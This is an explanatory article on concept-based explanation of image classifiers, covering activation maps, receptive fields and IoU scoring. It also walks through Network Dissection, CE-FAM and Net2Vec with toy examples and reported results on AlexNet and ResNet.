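# Concept-based explanation of visual classifiers: how image regions are represented and compared

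## Concepts, image regions and activation maps

Concept-based explanation methods describe how an image classifier works in terms of things that people can name, such as fur, wheels or buses. The classifier is a network that takes in an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". To get from the image to the scores, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which come without labels. A concept-based method links some of these numbers to a named property. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the presence of wheels may help explain why a network classifies an image as a vehicle.

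Many concept-based methods work on regions of an image. For example, someone outlines the cat in a photograph, and a researcher looks for activations that are high inside the outline and low outside it. If the search succeeds, the researcher then has the harder task of checking whether the same activations also pick out the cat in another photograph.

### From an image to a grid of activations

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides a recognition model into a feature extractor, which turns the image into activations, and a classifier head, which turns the activations into class scores. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the dominant design in computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, the extractor is a stack of convolutional layers.

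*Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), works through a small convolutional layer. The input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. The layer places the filter over a 5-by-5 patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the matching number in the patch, and adds up the products and a constant to get one number. It then slides the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions along each 32-pixel side, so it produces a 28-by-28 grid of numbers, called its activation map. Six filters produce six activation maps, which are the layer's six channels.

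The same block of numbers can also be divided by position. Each of the 28 × 28 positions has six numbers, one from every channel, and this list is the activation pixel for that position. It shows how all the detectors respond at one place, while an activation map shows where one detector responds.

Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's activation maps. Between layers, the network usually sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps. According to Li and colleagues, filters in the first layer often learn to detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to learn larger structures such as eyes or letters.

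Depth also changes how much of the image lies behind each activation pixel. The receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence a given activation pixel. In the first layer above it is 5 by 5. With filters of width *K* that move one pixel at a time, *L* layers give a receptive field of width 1 + *L*(*K* − 1), so a network with 3-by-3 filters would need 112 layers to span an image of 224 pixels, a common input size. Shrinking the grids along the way gets there much sooner. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general width for a network with a single path from input to output:

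$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Three layers of width-3 filters cover a region 7 pixels wide at stride 1 and 15 pixels wide at stride 2.

Araujo and colleagues computed receptive fields for the final grids of well-known CNNs: 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, with neighbouring activation pixels 32 image pixels apart. ResNet-50's final grid is therefore only seven positions wide for a 224-pixel image, and the whole image can affect the activations at every position. Each position still corresponds loosely to a place in the image, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more paths to the activation pixel and so influence it more. However, an object's surroundings can alter the activations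 at the object's own position. Earlier layers have smaller receptive fields, so the concept maps that *Visual-TCAV* (2024) produces from them are finer.

Transformers have largely replaced CNNs in vision since 2021. The vision transformer of *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) cuts an image of *H* by *W* pixels into *N* = *HW*/*P*² square patches of side *P*. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of side 16. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. An extra "class" token, which belongs to no patch, collects the information the classifier head uses. The layers then use self-attention to update every token with information from the others, without changing the number of tokens. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), nine patches and a class token go in as ten vectors and come out as ten.

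Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, recover a grid of what they call "quasi-activations" by dropping the class token and putting the patch tokens back in their original places. Nine patch tokens make a 3-by-3 grid, and each coordinate of the token vectors serves as a channel. The prefix "quasi" is apt because self-attention can bring in information from distant parts of the image in any layer. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that this breaks the direct association between neurons and image positions on which nearly all region-based methods rely.

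### Heatmaps and concept explanations

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, an overlay that marks the parts of the image that mattered most for a prediction. One common type weights each activation map by how strongly its channel raises the class score, adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. Because the maps are added together, the heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not which channels produced it, so the viewer has to guess what the evidence is.

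*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with three faces that a network sorted into age groups. All three heatmaps highlight the eyes. The researchers then separated the contributions of individual channels and looked at other images for which those channels mattered most. They found large irises and round eyes behind the prediction "3–7", more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows behind "25–32", and heavy wrinkles behind "60+".

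Achtibat and colleagues' second example is a bird, a northern flicker. The heatmap highlights its head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive. In the channel-by-channel analysis, the dotted texture of the plumage was the most relevant feature. A concept explanation of this kind shows which features the classifier used as well as where they are in the image. However, the researchers chose names such as "red spot" based on their own reading of the example images.

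Heatmaps are also local, meaning that each one concerns a single image. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, objects that they give no insight into a network's internal encodings, and she wants explanations that hold for many more images than anyone could inspect one by one. Researchers have to test whether a link between a concept and a set of channels holds that widely.

### Masks, overlap and a cat on a sofa

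The word "concept" has several meanings in this literature. Schwalbe defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe and that people can attach as a label to an image or a patch of one. This includes scenes ("rainy"), objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Lee and colleagues quote a narrower definition from a survey, which requires a concept to be important for the model's decision. The broader definition is better for testing because it leaves open whether a network uses the concept at all.

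Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function that gives each input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Representing a region requires such a value at every pixel. A concept mask assigns 1 to the pixels of an image that belong to the concept and 0 to the rest. A probe dataset is a collection of labelled images, often with masks, that researchers use to find or test concepts in a trained network.

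Concept segmentation means predicting a concept mask from a layer's activations. The usual score for the prediction is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two masks divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Pixel accuracy can be high even when a prediction is bad. If a cat fills 2% of an image, a mask that marks nothing is correct on 98% of the pixels, but its IoU is 0.

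A toy example, adapted from an illustration by Mikriukov and colleagues of a cat on a fluffy sofa, uses a layer with four positions and two channels. One channel responds to fluffy surfaces and the other to sofas.

| Image content | "Fluffy" channel | "Sofa" channel | Cat mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sofa | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can treat the fluffy channel as a prediction of the cat mask. It marks both cat positions and one sofa position, since the sofa is fluffy too. The channel and the mask overlap in two positions and together cover three, so the IoU is 2/3. The sofa channel has an IoU of 0 with the cat mask. No single channel in this layer matches the cat mask exactly, which is the reason for combining channels, as Net2Vec does.

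Real activations take many values, so a method that needs a binary mask must apply a cutoff. A grid seven positions wide must also be enlarged before it can be compared with a mask drawn at full resolution.

### Where the concepts come from

A post-hoc explanation leaves the trained network unchanged. The alternative is to build the explanation into the network. The standard example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes the class from that list alone. Building such a model requires control over the network's design and training. Its concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they stand for, a problem that Lee and colleagues list as concept leakage. Post-hoc methods avoid the redesign and are the only option for examining a network that is already in use.

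Methods also differ in whether a researcher chooses the concepts in advance. In some, the researcher supplies labelled images or masks of a concept such as "cat" and looks for a matching pattern in the activations. These methods can only report on concepts that someone thought to label. Others look for recurring patterns without labels, for example by grouping similar activation pixels into clusters. The software paper *Interpreto* (2025) describes post-hoc discovery as fitting a model to a collection of activations so that each learned concept becomes one dimension, attaching a meaning to each dimension, and then estimating how much each contributes to the predictions. Discovery can reveal patterns that nobody expected, but people still have to name them, and there may be no word for some of them.

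### The assumption behind comparing images

Unlike work on one image at a time, any claim about how a network represents cats in general needs a theory of what cats have in common. Mikriukov and colleagues explicitly state the assumption their method shares with earlier ones, which is that regions of the same category tend to activate similar channels in a well-trained layer.

To compare patterns across channels, researchers need a measure of similarity. Cosine similarity is a common choice. For two lists of numbers *u* and *v*, it is

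$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A value of 1 means that both point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposed. In the toy layer the two cat positions have the activation pixels (1, 0) and (1, 0), with a similarity of 1. The sofa position has (1, 1), and its similarity to either cat position is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Overall strength drops out, so (3, 0) is as similar to (1, 0) as (1, 0) is to itself. The same measure applies to concept vectors, lists of channel weights that stand for a concept in one layer. It makes sense only within a layer, because channel 5 of one layer has nothing to do with channel 5 of another.

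If the assumption held perfectly, one concept vector could represent all cats. Mikriukov and colleagues expect it to fail when a category varies too much (as when cars appear close up and far away), when labels are wrong, or when shallow layers have not yet merged the different variants of a concept. The assumption is also loosely worded. "Tend to" allows exceptions, and any image that does not fit can be blamed on a layer that is not "well-trained". It is therefore more useful to measure how similar the activations are for a given concept and layer.

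### Encoding, consistency and use

"The network represents cats" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Kůr and colleagues describe testing whether a layer encodes a concept by looking for a function of the layer's activations whose output is close to the human labels. Schwalbe treats the function's accuracy as a proxy for how well the layer encodes the concept, and wants the function to be simple because a complicated one makes the explanation itself hard to interpret. A high IoU on new images is good evidence that the layer contains the information, but a low IoU is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the concept may be encoded in a form that cannot be extracted by a simple function.

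An average score doesn't show whether a layer encodes a concept the same way in different images. Suppose a method finds cats with a mean IoU of 0.6. It might score 0.6 on every image, or it might score 0.9 on the two thirds that show furry cats and 0 on the third that show hairless ones, because hairless cats activate some other channel instead of the fluffy one. In the second case, the layer may well encode both kinds of cat, but differently, and only an image-by-image comparison would show this.

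*Does the prediction use the concept?* The toy layer's fluffy channel could trace every cat accurately and still have no effect on the class "cat" if the classifier head gives it a weight of zero. Achtibat and colleagues found that the images that activate a channel most strongly are not always those in which the channel is useful to the prediction, so they select example images by relevance to the output. Evidence that a prediction uses a concept has to involve the class score. *Visual-TCAV* includes an ox that a network classified as a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score, which even a high IoU for "spotted" could not have shown.

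## Network Dissection: one channel for each concept

The simplest way to tie a concept to a network's activations is to look for one channel that matches it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures this match by treating every channel of a CNN as a segmentation and scoring it against masks of more than a thousand concepts. If a channel's strong activations fall on lamps more than on anything else, it gets the label "lamp". The method requires no training, only a large set of labelled images to run through the network.

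### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues built a probe dataset, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden), by merging five existing collections of annotated images. They also used a program to label every pixel with one of eleven colour names. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported a total of 1,197 concepts in six categories in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work.

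| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | 38 |
| object | 584 | 491 |
| part | 234 | 854 |
| material | 32 | 1,703 |
| texture | 47 | 140 |
| colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376, and neither paper explains the difference. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most other labels apply to outlined regions.

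### From an activation map to a label

The procedure begins by setting a threshold for each channel. Bau and colleagues ran all of Broden through the network, collected every value in the channel's activation maps, and chose the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of the values exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each channel has its own threshold, so it doesn't matter whether its values are generally large or small. The 0.5% applies to the dataset as a whole, so a channel can be active over half of one image and nowhere in the next hundred.

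Bau and colleagues then enlarged the activation map to the resolution of the concept mask by placing each activation at the centre of its receptive field and interpolating between neighbours. All pixels with values at or above $T_k$ form the channel's predicted mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$.

The score compares this prediction with the labelled mask $L_c(x)$ of a concept $c$, with sums over many images:

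$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Summing the pixels across images before dividing gives images with large objects more weight than averaging each image's IoU would. Activations in images without the concept also lower the score because they enlarge the union. The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, since an image that nobody annotated for materials can't show whether a channel detects wood.

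A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the channel gets the label with the highest IoU. To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues counted "unique detectors", the number of different concepts with at least one matching channel, so ten channels for "dog" add one to the count.

### Why the cut-off is so low

An IoU of 0.04 would be a terrible result for an ordinary segmentation model. Here, however, the 0.5% threshold limits how high the score can go. Suppose that a channel is active on 0.5% of the pixels and that a concept covers 10% of them. In the best case every active pixel lies on the concept. The intersection is then 0.5% of the pixels and the union is 10%, so

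$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{0.005}{0.10} = 0.05$$

A channel that is never active outside the concept would barely pass. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no channel can pass. The same cut-off is lenient for small concepts, as the last column of this table shows.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the channel's active pixels that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
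|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 15% | 0.03 | impossible |

If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a channel can count as a detector for it even when 92% of the channel's active pixels lie outside it. The overlap is still about 15 times what would be expected by chance, but "detector" overstates how well the channel matches the concept.

The calculation assumes that the channel is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the scored images, but the threshold guarantees that share only for Broden as a whole. If the channel is active on 2% of the pixels in the scored images, the ceiling for a concept that covers 10% of them rises to 0.2. Zhou and colleagues found IoUs well above 0.04, including channels for "bus" and "airplane" that scored above 0.25. According to Bau and colleagues, other cut-offs change the number of detectors in each network but not how the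 networks rank.

### Human ratings of the labels

Bau and colleagues tested the method's labels on AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise 205 types of scene. They compared the labels with short descriptions that people had written after looking at the image patches that activated each channel most. Other raters confirmed a description for 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, conv5. For each of these channels, a further group saw 15 highlighted patches with either the human description or the method's label, and voted on whether the phrase fitted most of the patches.

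Raters judged 71% of the method's conv5 labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human labels. In the first layer, they judged 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human labels descriptive. Zhou and colleagues report that in conv5, raters judged 75% of the method's object labels descriptive but only 39% of its texture labels. The 71% excludes the 62 channels for which people had found no convincing description, so it is not the share of all channels with a good label.

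Showing raters only the strongest activations can also hide labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a channel that is active only for cats and dogs. Every patch the raters see contains a pet, so they would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". They never see the images that could expose the mistake, such as bears and flamingos, which leave the channel inactive. The paper also tests 18 measures of label quality by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels or adding as many false ones. A sound measure should fall in both cases. IoU did, but ratings of the strongest activations did not fall when false labels were added. In this respect, the IoU that Network Dissection uses to assign labels is a better test than the human vote that was supposed to validate them.

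The labels also varied plausibly across layers and networks. Colours and textures dominated AlexNet's first two layers, and more objects and parts appeared in conv5. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising the objects in it. A network trained to colourise black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

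### The rotation test

With over a thousand concepts, almost any pattern of activation might match one of them. Bau and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random combinations of channels look just as meaningful as single channels. If that were true in general, labelling individual channels would be arbitrary.

Network Dissection tested this by treating the 256 activations at each conv5 location as a point in a space with one axis per channel, then rotating the axes at random. Each new channel was therefore a weighted mixture of all 256 old ones. Running the procedure again on the rotated channels found 80% fewer unique detectors. The loss was smaller for partial rotations and grew with the angle.

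The rotation destroys no information. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations, $g$ for the rest of the network and $Q$ for the rotation, the later layers can simply undo it:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r), \qquad r = Qf(x)$$

The new network $g'$ gives exactly the same predictions as the old one. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They retrained AlexNet's later layers with and without the rotation and got accuracies of 51.7% and 51.9%, respectively.

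The test is good evidence that AlexNet's channels match human concepts far better than random mixtures of channels do. It also shows that a network can lose most of these matches without becoming less accurate. It does not show that single channels match concepts best, because random mixtures are a weak baseline. Net2Vec later found that a mixture fitted to a particular concept usually matches it better than any single channel does.

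The result also doesn't hold for every network. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, attribute it to ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. ReLU acts on each channel separately. Swapping two channels before ReLU has the same effect as swapping them afterwards, but this isn't true of rotations in general, so ReLU treats the channel axes differently from other directions. Godfrey and colleagues predicted that the effect would disappear without ReLU, and repeated the test on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Rotation reduced the number of matching channels in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a ResNet-50 without ReLU at the end of each block of layers, where the number stayed the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that also lacks an activation function at that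 point, the number rose. The last two networks had far fewer matching channels than the first before rotation.

Rotation also doesn't show whether a prediction depends on a labelled channel. To study this separately, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of the channels and scored each channel by multiplying its total activation by its weight for the predicted class. For one photograph classified as "gardening", the highest-scoring channels were those for person, arm, plate and potted plant. In another photograph, the classifier misclassified gardening as cutting vegetables, and one of the highest-scoring channels was a table detector that was active on the ground.

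### Weak activations, missing concepts and shared channels

Network Dissection uses only the highest 0.5% of a channel's values. Zhou and colleagues justify this tight threshold with two channels that match "painting" and "horse" at 0.5%. At looser thresholds, both channels best match the colour brown, so the strongest activations are the most specific.

The strongest activations may not be the most important ones, though. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activation accounted for only 1.5% of a channel's total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. Weaker activations can also have a different meaning. One channel responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen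 and Weng ranked whole images, while Network Dissection ranks positions within them, so the percentages don't carry over exactly, but a label based on the top 0.5% would very likely leave out the channel's response to dog-like animals.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore divides a channel's activations into several ranges and labels each one. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), masking the other ranges changed predictions about as much as masking the highest one. The lowest ranges were less informative because most channels received the same labels there, such as "sky or blue".

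A second limit is the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify a channel for "the corner of a room", because Broden has no such concept. A channel for the legs of wooden stools would also score poorly, since it covers only a small part of the "chair" masks. A different set of labelled images can give the same channel a different label.

Finally, a channel may respond to several concepts. Zhou and colleagues show one channel in the network GoogLeNet that is active on both horses and dogs, and another that is active on white ellipsoids and jets. A single label describes only part of what such a channel detects. Later researchers replaced the label with a logical formula such as "(cat or car) and white". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a search that keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional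 Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length. The older search had returned a different formula for 9% of the channels they examined in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The gain in overlap was small, with the mean IoU for the affected ResNet channels rising from 0.073 to 0.077. La Rosa and Gilpin kept the top-0.5% threshold, which keeps these scores low, as it does for single labels.

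### Labels without a fixed vocabulary

Recent work has mostly removed the need for a list like Broden's. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses segmentation models that produce a mask from a text description. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses no masks. A language model takes the labels that have scored best so far for a channel and generates a new one, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the channel's average activation on those pictures becomes the new label's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the method selects the label with the highest score. In one case the search began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the selected labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

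However, LINE reduces each activation map to a single number, so the label no longer comes with a region. Zaigrajew and colleagues also warn that the search may explore only one meaning of a channel that has several.

### CE-FAM: combining activation maps

In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) noticed that the channel that best shows a concept varies from image to image. They still use image regions, but they combine activation maps instead of relying on a single channel for each concept. Their method uses CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into vectors in a shared space, where a picture of a cat lies close to the words "a photo of a cat".

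CE-FAM averages each activation map of the classifier to one number and joins the results from several layers into a long vector. A small added network learns to convert this vector into the one that CLIP produces for the same image. The similarity between its output and CLIP's vector for a phrase $t$ is the concept's score, $S^t$. To find the region, the method makes an ordinary heatmap from a layer's activation maps $A_k$, except that the weights $\beta_k^t$ reflect each channel's effect on $S^t$ instead of on a class score:

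$$R_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \beta_k^t A_k\right)$$

The method does this for each layer and selects the layer in which masking the most important channels lowers $S^t$ the most. Masking the same channels and measuring the change in the class score instead of $S^t$ gives an estimate of how much the concept contributed to the prediction. In one test, a ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. CE-FAM assigned "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class, and when Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow areas, the network classified the bird correctly.

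CE-FAM was compared with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, two methods that use CLIP to label single channels, on the 63,305 images of Broden. A region counted as a hit if it scored above 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no better than a random region and 1 means perfect. Each method could propose four candidate regions, and only the best one counted. The hit rates for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Concept type | CE-FAM | CLIP-Dissect | WWW |
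|---|---|---|---|
| object | 43.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% |
| part | 18.5% | 11.3% | 5.2% |
| material | 25.5% | 19.8% | 6.3% |
| colour | 11.4% | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| average | 24.7% | 19.9% | 11.4% |

Combining channels helped most with objects, while single channels did better on colours. Part of the gap arises because CE-FAM produces a region for every concept, whereas the other two methods leave some concepts without a channel, and these count as misses. With only the top candidate allowed, CE-FAM's average fell to 14.9%, compared with 10.5% and 4.8% for the other two methods. The difference was largest in a vision transformer, where CE-FAM reached 19.3% and the single-channel methods less than 2%.

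CE-FAM's weights are also specific to each image. The added network is non-linear, so a channel's importance for "cat" can change from one image to the next. The method can show where the evidence for a cat lies in a given image, but it doesn't provide one set of weights for cats in general.

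## Net2Vec: a weighted combination of channels

Network Dissection matches each channel to the concept that fits it best. Net2Vec, which Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2018, instead finds the weighted combination of a layer's channels that best reproduces a given concept's masks, without changing the network itself. The weights, one per channel, form the concept vector.

### From channel weights to a mask

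Net2Vec first applies Network Dissection's thresholds, so that each activation map has a 1 where the activation is in the top 0.5% of the channel's values and a 0 elsewhere. It then multiplies each binary map by its channel's weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k} w_k \, [A_k(x) > T_k]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

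Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation map of channel $k$ for image $x$, $T_k$ is the channel's threshold and $w_k$ is its weight. The square brackets equal 1 where the condition inside them holds and 0 elsewhere. The predicted mask consists of the positions where the output is above 0.5, which means the weighted sum is above zero.

In the cat-and-sofa layer, the fluffy channel alone had an IoU of 2/3 with the cat mask because it also marked the sofa. The calculation below combines the two channels, with a weight of +1 for the fluffy channel and −1 for the sofa channel.

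| Image content | "Fluffy" | "Sofa" | Weighted sum | After sigmoid | Predicted mask | Cat mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| sofa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The IoU rises to 1 because of the sofa channel, although that channel is never active on the cat. A concept vector can therefore depend on the object's surroundings as well as the object itself.

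Schwalbe describes the weighted sum as a 1 × 1 convolution, a filter that covers a single position. The same weights apply at every position, and each prediction depends only on the activations at its own position, so the model can't compare neighbouring positions to learn that a cat's ears are above its eyes.

Thresholding the channels limits which positions their weighted sum can mark. AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 channels, each active at 0.5% of positions, so an average of only 1.28 channels are active at each position. Where no channel is active, the weighted sum is zero regardless of the weights, and that part of the object stays unmarked.

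### Learning the weights

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labelled masks:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \Big[ \alpha \, M(x;w) \, L_c(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1 - M(x;w)\big)\big(1 - L_c(x)\big) \Big]$$

*N* is the number of training images and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled mask. The formula multiplies pixel by pixel and sums the products over each image. The first product is large when the prediction marks pixels that belong to the concept, and the second is large when it leaves background pixels unmarked. Both grow with correct predictions, so the minus sign makes a better mask give a lower loss.

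The factor α balances the two. As Fong and Vedaldi explain in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, 1 − α is the average share of an image that the concept fills. For a cat that covers 2 of an image's 100 pixels, α is 0.98. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss under equal weights of 0.5.

| Predicted mask | IoU | Loss with equal weights | Loss with α = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| marks nothing | 0 | −49 | −1.96 |
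| marks everything | 0.02 | −1 | −1.96 |
| marks exactly the cat | 1 | −50 | −3.92 |

With equal weights, an empty mask has almost as good a loss as a perfect one, so training could easily converge to it. The balanced loss makes an empty mask no better than a full one and keeps both far from the best value.

However, the balanced loss doesn't reward quite the same thing as IoU. Suppose that a share *p* of the pixels with a certain pattern of active channels belong to the concept. Marking one more such pixel changes the loss, on average, by an amount proportional to

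$$-\alpha p + (1-\alpha)(1-p) = (1-\alpha) - p$$

This is negative whenever *p* is greater than 1 − α. Marking a pattern therefore lowers the loss whenever the concept is more common in that pattern than average. If cats cover 2% of the pixels, marking a pattern that belongs to a cat 10% of the time lowers the loss, although nine out of ten of the marked pixels would be wrong. For small concepts, the loss can therefore be low even when the mask is too large and the IoU is poor.

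### Why the model is linear

Suppose a researcher trained a large segmentation network on the activations of AlexNet's first layer. The network would probably find cats very well, because these activations retain much of the information in the image. But the first layer mostly detects edges and colours, so the ability to recognise cats would come from the added network. The researcher could get a similar result by training that network on the raw pixels instead.

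A powerful model can thus learn the concept itself instead of reading it from the layer. A linear model with one weight per channel is much less able to do this, so if it finds cats in new images, the layer must already separate cats from most other things. The linear model also meets Schwalbe's demand for simplicity, since its weights show directly which channels count for or against a concept.

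A linear model misses information that a layer encodes nonlinearly. For example, a concept might be present only where exactly one of two channels is active. Each channel would need a positive weight to mark the positions where it is active alone. But the concept is absent where both are active, so the two weights would have to add up to zero or less. No pair of weights meets both conditions, even though the two channels completely determine the concept.

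Later researchers relaxed Net2Vec's restriction of the model to one position. According to Schwalbe, one extension uses a window of several positions to give the model more context. The model is still linear, but it can learn some spatial arrangements itself, so its success is slightly weaker evidence about what the layer represents.

### Results on AlexNet

Fong and Vedaldi tested the method on all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, with the 682 Broden concepts that have masks. They learned the weights on some of the images and measured IoU on others. For most concepts, the combination gave a higher IoU than the best single channel. The relative gain was largest for colours, where the IoU was up to four times as high. Fong and Vedaldi report absolute improvements of up to 0.4.

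To test how many channels a concept needs, Net2Vec kept only the channels with the largest absolute weights and relearned their weights. The average IoU peaked at different numbers of channels for different kinds of concept.

| Concept type | Channels at the peak |
|---|---|
| part | about 8 |
| material | about 8 |
| object | 16 |
| colour | 128 |

These numbers don't show how many channels carry information about a concept. Extra channels can lower the score on new images because training fits their weights to quirks of the training images. Fong and Vedaldi think this overfitting probably explains why the scores for "bird" and "cow" peaked at a small number of channels and then declined slightly, while the score for "tv monitor" declined sharply. The scores for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving with more channels.

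Colours may need many channels partly because they often fill large parts of an image. Eight channels that are each active on 0.5% of positions can cover at most 4% of the probe dataset, whereas 128 such channels can cover up to 64%. A mask for "blue" may therefore need many channels just to cover the sky.

When images were ranked by how strongly they activated AlexNet's best single channel for "train", the first train appeared in 27th place. When images were ranked instead by the weighted sum of channels, Fong and Vedaldi found that most of the top images made sense for "train", though the first and fourth did not. The images they accepted included buses and a washing machine, which they thought looked like trains.

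For a considerable minority of concepts, the combination did worse than the best single channel. Giving all the other channels a weight of zero would reproduce that channel, but training minimises the loss, whereas the best channel is chosen directly by IoU. Most of the failures were concepts that fill about 1% of an image, or fewer than two of the 13 × 13 positions in AlexNet's conv5 grid. Fong and Vedaldi found training on these concepts difficult and unstable. Other failures were concepts with too few training images.

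Grid resolution also complicates comparisons between layers. In AlexNet, IoU generally improved with depth, but in GoogLeNet, two layers with 14 × 14 grids did better than the later layers with 7 × 7 grids. A deeper layer may represent an object more clearly and still get a lower score because its grid is too coarse to capture the outline.

### Channels that serve several concepts

If a concept needs several channels and a layer has more concepts than channels, the concepts have to share channels. Researchers call this distributed coding: each concept corresponds to a pattern over many channels, so a channel takes part in many patterns. Mikriukov and colleagues consider it typical for a channel to be "polysemantic", meaning it corresponds to more than one concept.

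Fong and Vedaldi looked for the clearest cases among the 256 channels of conv5. They found 13 that, used alone, had an IoU above 0.15 for at least two concepts on both the training and held-out images. Six of them are listed here with their held-out scores.

| Channel | Concepts and IoU |
|---|---|
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 130 | cat 0.26, dog 0.15 |
| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
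| 206 | viaduct 0.17, aqueduct 0.15 |
| 55 | tunnel 0.21, washer 0.18 |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

Not all of these channels mix unrelated concepts. Viaducts and aqueducts look similar, so channel 206 seems to match two concepts mainly because Broden labels them separately. Fong and Vedaldi think that channel 66 responds to the torso of a farm animal, which is a coherent feature without a common name. Channel 248 seems to respond to round, swirling patterns. The number of concepts per channel therefore depends on the list of labels as well as the network.

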